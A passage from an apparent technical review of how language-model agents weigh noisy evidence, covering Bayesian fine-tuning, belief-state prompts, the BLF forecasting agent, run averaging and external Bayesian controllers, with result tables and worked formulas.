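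Favouring individual news may not be a mistake. Someone's own pay rise predicts their future income better than national growth does, and the prompts didn't specify how precise either signal was, so there is no correct ratio to compare with. It also isn't sample-size neglect, because the two signals measure different things.

Wang and Liu then generated 1,000 examples from a rational filter and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. The filter gave individual news twice the weight of aggregate news.

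| Qwen2.5-7B, household | Old forecast (a) | Individual news (b) | Aggregate news (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.38 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| After training | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Target | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Training more than halved the response to both kinds of news and brought it close to the target. The model treated the two less equally after training, with individual news going from 1.6 to 1.9 times the weight of aggregate news. The interaction d disappeared for households. For executives it went from slightly positive to slightly negative, and their final weights were 0.49 for individual news and 0.30 for aggregate news.

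Wang and Liu count the high weight on the old forecast as a remaining bias, because the three weights add up to about 1.6. But in three of the four household cases, the trained model's average answer was exactly 3 + 0.4 × individual news + 0.2 × aggregate news. This rule makes sense if the news describes changes on top of the 3% forecast, a natural reading of the prompt. The old forecast also never varied, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the models relied on it.

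Some of the executive results are unreliable. The paper prints identical average answers for Gemini and for Qwen before training, and those averages don't match the weights it reports for either model.

### Whether the skill survives outside the training task

The main objection to this kind of training is that it needs a task with known, simple statistics. The users in the flight task have four fixed preferences and never choose by mistake. An agent's tools, however, fail at unknown rates, and their errors can be correlated.

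Qiu and colleagues tested the flight-trained models on tasks that were not in their training. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task. The web shopping task uses real products with long descriptions, and it has too many possible preferences for an exact Bayesian program to handle. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| | No extra training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Trained on shopping itself |
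|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

The skill clearly transfers, but part of it may be a general habit of learning from the user's feedback, which oracle teaching also produces. The advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching therefore better measures what the Bayesian answers add. In shopping, this advantage was 12 points for Gemma, 7 for Llama and a statistically insignificant 3 for Qwen. Like the flight task, the shopping task is also simplified by fixed goals and a user who always picks the best match.

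Qiu and colleagues had 500 people state their preferences and then choose flights, and the choices matched the stated preferences only about 60% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that people always choose according to their preferences, so one careless choice can make it permanently rule out a person's true preferences. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests, one random choice cut its accuracy from 81% to 68%. The Bayes-trained Gemma performed better than its teacher when between 10% and 60% of a simulated user's choices were wrong, probably because it had copied the Assistant's strict rule only approximately. A teacher for tool-using agents should allow for faulty observations from the start.

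Another reply to the objection is to train on many different problems. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model invent more than 10,000 situations, such as sports tournaments and medical cases, and write a small probabilistic program for each. They ran the programs to get a full probability distribution for every question, then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on these distributions. A version trained only on sports also became more accurate on medical cases. Training on the full distribution worked better than training on its average, which fits the idea that models learn from seeing how uncertain an answer should be.

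But this broad training barely raised Llama's accuracy on Qiu and colleagues' flight questions, from 37.8% to 39.3%. Its probabilities improved a lot, from 2.91 to 1.25 on a logarithmic score where lower is better, but giving each of the three flights a probability of one third would do better still, scoring 1.10. Llama had become less overconfident without learning much more about the user. The classifiers that Igoe and colleagues moved to a new field of biology showed a similar pattern.

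The models trained in these experiments all had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models that reason before answering may have less to gain, at least on easy problems. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and several other commercial models made no errors when a probability depended on at most one feature of the data, but made some when it depended on three or five.

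## Written belief states and calculation outside the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change where an agent keeps its belief. The simplest change is to prompt the model to write its belief down. A program can also pass that written belief from one step to the next, or update the belief in place of the model.

### Telling the model to track its belief

*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the prompt on a text-only model that had to answer a multiple-choice question about an image it couldn't see, by questioning a small vision model that was often wrong. For each question, the researchers drew five replies from the vision model and passed on one at random, with a score such as 4/5 showing how many of the five, including that one, gave the same answer.

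The belief-state prompt tells the model to start with equal probabilities for all options, update them after each reply, cross-check replies with low scores, and answer once it is at least 90% sure. The researchers compared it with an ordinary agent prompt that asks for a thought before each action. The table averages their results over three kinds of question and two vision models. A model's confidence is measured by how often five runs agreed on an answer. The calibration error is the average gap between that confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

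| | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, belief prompt | Calibration error, ordinary prompt | Calibration error, belief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 53% | 58% | 25 | 17 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46% | 46% | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 45% | 31 | 29 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44% | 45% | 32 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | 42% | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 36% | 37 | 26 |
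| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 35% | 36 | 26 |

People who questioned the same vision models got 77% right, and the vision models alone got 28%. The belief prompt clearly improved accuracy only in the strongest model, and nearly all of that gain came from questions about charts. The prompt improved calibration in six of the seven models for which the researchers measured it, but it made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate and less well calibrated. It also roughly doubled the number of calls to the vision model.

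The choice of questions exaggerates the gap between models and people. The researchers kept only questions that at least one person had solved without seeing the image and that the vision model had answered correctly in one to five of eleven attempts. The chart questions have yes-or-no answers, so the vision model's most frequent answer to each was wrong. An agent that trusted it as it would an ordinary tool would score below 50%, as most of the models did. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model works around a misleading tool more than how well it weighs the answers of an ordinary noisy one.

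### What the consistency scores can't reveal

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the models used the scores by giving Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B the true scores, random scores or no scores. The true scores helped on most of the perception and chart questions. They sometimes made answers worse on questions about particular cultures, because the vision model could be consistently wrong. People's accuracy dropped sharply when the scores were random, so people seem to have relied on the scores more than the models did.

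The five replies are dependent observations, so the score stays high when they share a misconception. Drawing eleven replies instead of five barely changed accuracy.

In one example, the question was how a woman's boots and jeans were positioned. The vision model's output was first that the jeans were over the boots (4/5), then that the boots were over the jeans (5/5). A human player who got these answers stopped asking about overlap, asked what was near each item, and correctly concluded that they were side by side. Two language models also identified contradictions in the answers they received, but one concluded that the jeans were over the boots and the other that the boots were over the jeans.

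The written belief may also be a poor reflection of the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues replayed the conversations and asked the models for their probabilities at each step. On everyday scenes, Qwen2.5-7B assigned one answer a probability above 70% after the first piece of evidence in 46% of conversations, compared with 13% for Qwen3.5-122B. By the end, the smaller model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 93% when that answer was wrong and 89% when it was right. The prompt had told it to answer once it was 90% sure, so these final probabilities probably reflect the prompt more than the evidence.

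Models gave coin tosses their proper weight again once the counts were written down, because they did arithmetic with those counts. The belief prompt doesn't specify how far a reply with a score of 4/5 should move a probability, so it gives the models no such arithmetic to do. Training Qwen3-8B on 1,800 of its own successful conversations didn't solve this problem either, since accuracy rose on some sets of questions and fell on others.

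### Carrying a belief from step to step

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) gives the written belief a fixed form. The agent, called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), searches the web for evidence about yes-or-no questions. With every action, it fills in a record with a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The record becomes part of the model's input for the next step, and the agent has at most ten steps. Despite the name, the model chooses each new probability itself, without a formula.

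Murphy tested BLF on 400 past questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Half came from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, and for these the prompt included the crowd's current estimate, usually the market price. The other half asked whether a published number, such as a share price, would rise. The score is the Brier index:

Brier index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

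Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The table compares BLF with the same agent without the belief record.

| | Market questions, no record | Change with record, market | Change with record, data | Change with record, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | +5.3 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

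Repeating the crowd estimate scores 81.5 on the market questions. Without the record, all three models did worse, even though their prompts included the estimate, so their searches led them away from a good starting belief. With the record, the two Gemini models did better than the crowd estimate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average Brier score on these questions fell from 0.045 to 0.025.

Murphy doesn't know why the record helped the Gemini models but not GPT-5.4. With the record, the standard deviation across runs on the same market question fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by a similar amount for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose slightly for GPT-5.4. The record may have kept the Gemini models from overreacting to whatever they had just read, or it may have led them to search for more useful information, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

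A smaller experiment tested whether the record could replace the transcript. One version of the agent kept the full history, and the other kept only the latest record, action and result. On 92 questions with complete runs, the short-memory version scored 75.1 and the full-history version scored 72.7. The difference could be chance, but nothing suggests that discarding the transcript did harm. This is encouraging because some models in the coin experiments gave a summary far too little weight.

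### Averaging five runs

An agent's probability can still swing widely within a single run. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the agent's probability went from 50% to 5% after the first search and to 65% after the next page. It stayed there through seven more steps, then fell to 28% when the agent submitted its forecast. The agent had found nothing new, but the model had only then put together two earlier clues that the site's maps were fixed images. The site didn't make the change, so this forecast was the most accurate of five runs, which averaged 57%.

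BLF runs each question five times and combines the forecasts by taking a plain mean or by averaging their log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, so that the system enters 50% for it, the plain mean is 86% and the log-odds method gives about 91%.

plain mean = (4 × 95% + 50%) / 5 = 86%

average log-odds = (4 × 2.94 + 0) / 5 = 2.36, which is a probability of 91%

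The failed run lowers the plain mean by 9 percentage points and the log-odds average by 4. But averaging log-odds also gives a single extreme run more influence. If four runs give 50% and one gives 98%, the plain mean is 60% and the log-odds average is 69%. If the last run gave 99.99%, the log-odds average would be 86%. BLF limits this influence by requiring each run to submit a forecast between 2% and 98%.

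In Murphy's tests, averaging more runs improved the forecasts, and averaging log-odds instead of taking the plain mean improved them only slightly more. The results in the table use the plain mean. Either average is safer than adding the log-odds, because the five runs share a model and a search engine. Adding the log-odds of four runs at 95% would give 99.999%, as if each run had found separate evidence.

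### Giving the calculation to a program

In BLF, the model decides how far each result should move the probability. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives that job to a program. In its task, an agent looks for an object that could be in any of several places, and the program rules out places as the agent searches. When the object was more likely to be in some places than others, agents that saw the probabilities earned rewards sooner than agents that saw only the list of remaining places, although both did about equally well by the end. The agents therefore used probabilities they hadn't calculated. But the program only had to eliminate places, which is much easier than weighing noisy readings.

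Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents in general should work this way. The language model and the tools supply evidence. A separate program, the controller, holds a belief about something that matters for the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests or which of three faults caused an outage. It updates the belief with

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio of the message)^α

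The exponent α represents the source's reliability. When α is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. When α is 0.5, a message with a likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by only 3.2. The controller can lower α for sources that have predicted outcomes badly or that repeat other sources. It makes another tool call only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

One argument for a controller is that a model's token probabilities describe the next word, so they can be high even when the outcome of the task is very uncertain. Another is that a controller needs explicit penalties for errors and tool calls, which prompts usually leave vague. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that ordinary prompting works well on short tasks with low stakes, and that there is little evidence so far that agents need an explicit controller. They expect a controller's advantage to grow as tasks get longer and sources overlap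 more, but they report no experiments. The biochemical campaigns offer some indirect support, because Akke and colleagues found that none of their agents matched the best statistical model on average.

### A procedure for a repeated noisy tool

For a tool that returns numbers, a controller could work like this:

1. Store every reading with its source, time and settings, and discard repeated copies of the same message. (A new measurement that happens to return the same number isn't a copy.)
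2. Estimate the noise σ by measuring one thing several times. Estimate the malfunction rate ε from cases with known answers, and the correlation ρ between the errors of readings from the same source.
3. For each reading x, calculate its likelihood under each hypothesis:

   likelihood = (1 − ε) × bell-curve density of x + ε × density of x in a malfunction

4. Add α × log(likelihood ratio) to the log-odds for each reading, where α = 1/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] and k is the number of readings from that source. Recalculate the total whenever k changes.
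5. Calculate the expected loss from deciding now and the average expected loss after one more reading. If the difference is larger than the cost of a reading, re-test. Otherwise, decide.

The exponent in step 4 discounts readings that share a source. It depends on how much the readings overlap, unlike the instruction to count each source once.

The noisy tool from the earlier example measures a value that is either 70 or 80, and it malfunctions 5% of the time. Its errors are independent, so α is 1. A wrong decision costs 100 and a reading costs 5. The first two readings are 95 and 70.

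| Readings so far | Probability of 80 | Expected loss if the agent decides now | Expected loss after one more reading | Value of a re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 70 | 38% | 37.6 | 16.4 | 21.2 |
| 95, 70, 70 | 8% | 7.7 | 6.1 | 1.6 |

After two readings, a re-test is worth about four times its cost. If it returns 70, another re-test is worth less than its cost of 5, so the program stops and chooses 70. An agent that kept re-testing until it was certain would waste readings, and one that trusted the reading of 95 would probably be wrong. The ledger that made little difference in the assay campaigns only kept records and computed averages, and left the model to decide when to stop.

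The procedure can stop a search too early because it looks only one reading ahead, and sometimes no single reading could change the decision but three together could. Papamarkou and colleagues still recommend such shortcuts because calculating the value of every possible sequence of calls would take too long. A tool can also stay broken. Its malfunctions then aren't independent, so the next reading should come from a different instrument.

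### When exact calculation gives worse answers

The main objection is that Bayes' rule gives results only as accurate as its likelihoods. A developer can measure an instrument's noise but can't look up how probable a certain news article would be if a forecast were going to come true. The obvious substitute is to ask a language model to estimate that probability.

Murphy tried this by replaying the evidence that agents had collected for 80 questions. Gemini 3 Flash rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each batch of search results would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. A program turned the ratings into an update:

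update = α × ln[(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

With α at 1, ratings of 8 and 5 add 0.44 to the log-odds. The starting probabilities alone had a Brier index of 63.1, and the simplest version of the calculation scored the same. The best of eight versions, which used summaries of the evidence and took earlier evidence into account, scored 65.7. The model's own probabilities, based on the same evidence, scored 70.4. Murphy picked the best α for each version on these same questions, which favours the calculation. The best values were between 0 and 0.35, so the program did best when it discarded most of the adjustment from the ratings.

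*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke et al., 2026) compared several ways for a model to update its beliefs, measuring how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, a quantity it calls the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact calculation, which suggests that the models' own probabilities were wrong.

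For example, suppose a model judges that a result is 20 times more likely if a drug works, when it is only twice as likely. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that the drug works using the model's estimate, but 67% using the correct one. A more cautious model that moves only to 75% breaks Bayes' rule but ends much closer to the correct answer. A measure of this kind can't detect the improvement, because it takes the stated probabilities as given. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) notes that every rule except Bayes' loses information under the standard version of such a measure, but that this depends on how one chooses to measure information.

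The objection is strong against a controller that asks a model for its likelihoods, and much weaker against one that uses measured error rates, as in the procedure for a numerical tool. Tools that return text but have a track record fall between these cases. For them, Papamarkou and colleagues propose learning from past tasks how well each kind of message predicted the outcome, and reducing α when the predictions start to fail. This requires a history of similar tasks with known outcomes, which a new agent won't have.

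The objection also doesn't show that a model's own updates are safe. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) reports that models' beliefs were often better before they saw extra information than afterwards. The better method seems to depend on the model and the task, so a developer has to compare the methods on questions with known outcomes. That comparison should include the starting belief with no update, since it beat three of the forecasting agents.

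### Whether larger models need less help

If models become more Bayesian as they get larger, calculation outside the model may become less useful. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models from five families, all trained only to predict text. They correlated the change in each model's log-odds after a piece of evidence with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. This correlation, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, was higher in larger and more capable models.

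This result suggests that models update in the right direction, but it doesn't show that they update by the right amount, because correlation ignores scale. A model whose every update was five times too large could still have a perfect coefficient of 1. A model can also be perfectly coherent while using the wrong likelihoods, which is the problem that Chen and colleagues found. Coherence in both stated and internal beliefs can fade during a task, as it did in the games of Sobotka and colleagues.

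A newer paper, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), reports less encouraging results for direct answers. Stronger models mostly gave consistent probabilities when they stated them all in one conversation, but probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as adding up to one. Without reasoning, models from several families and release years failed to update accurately, even in a simple simulated protein task where a short formula gives the exact answer.
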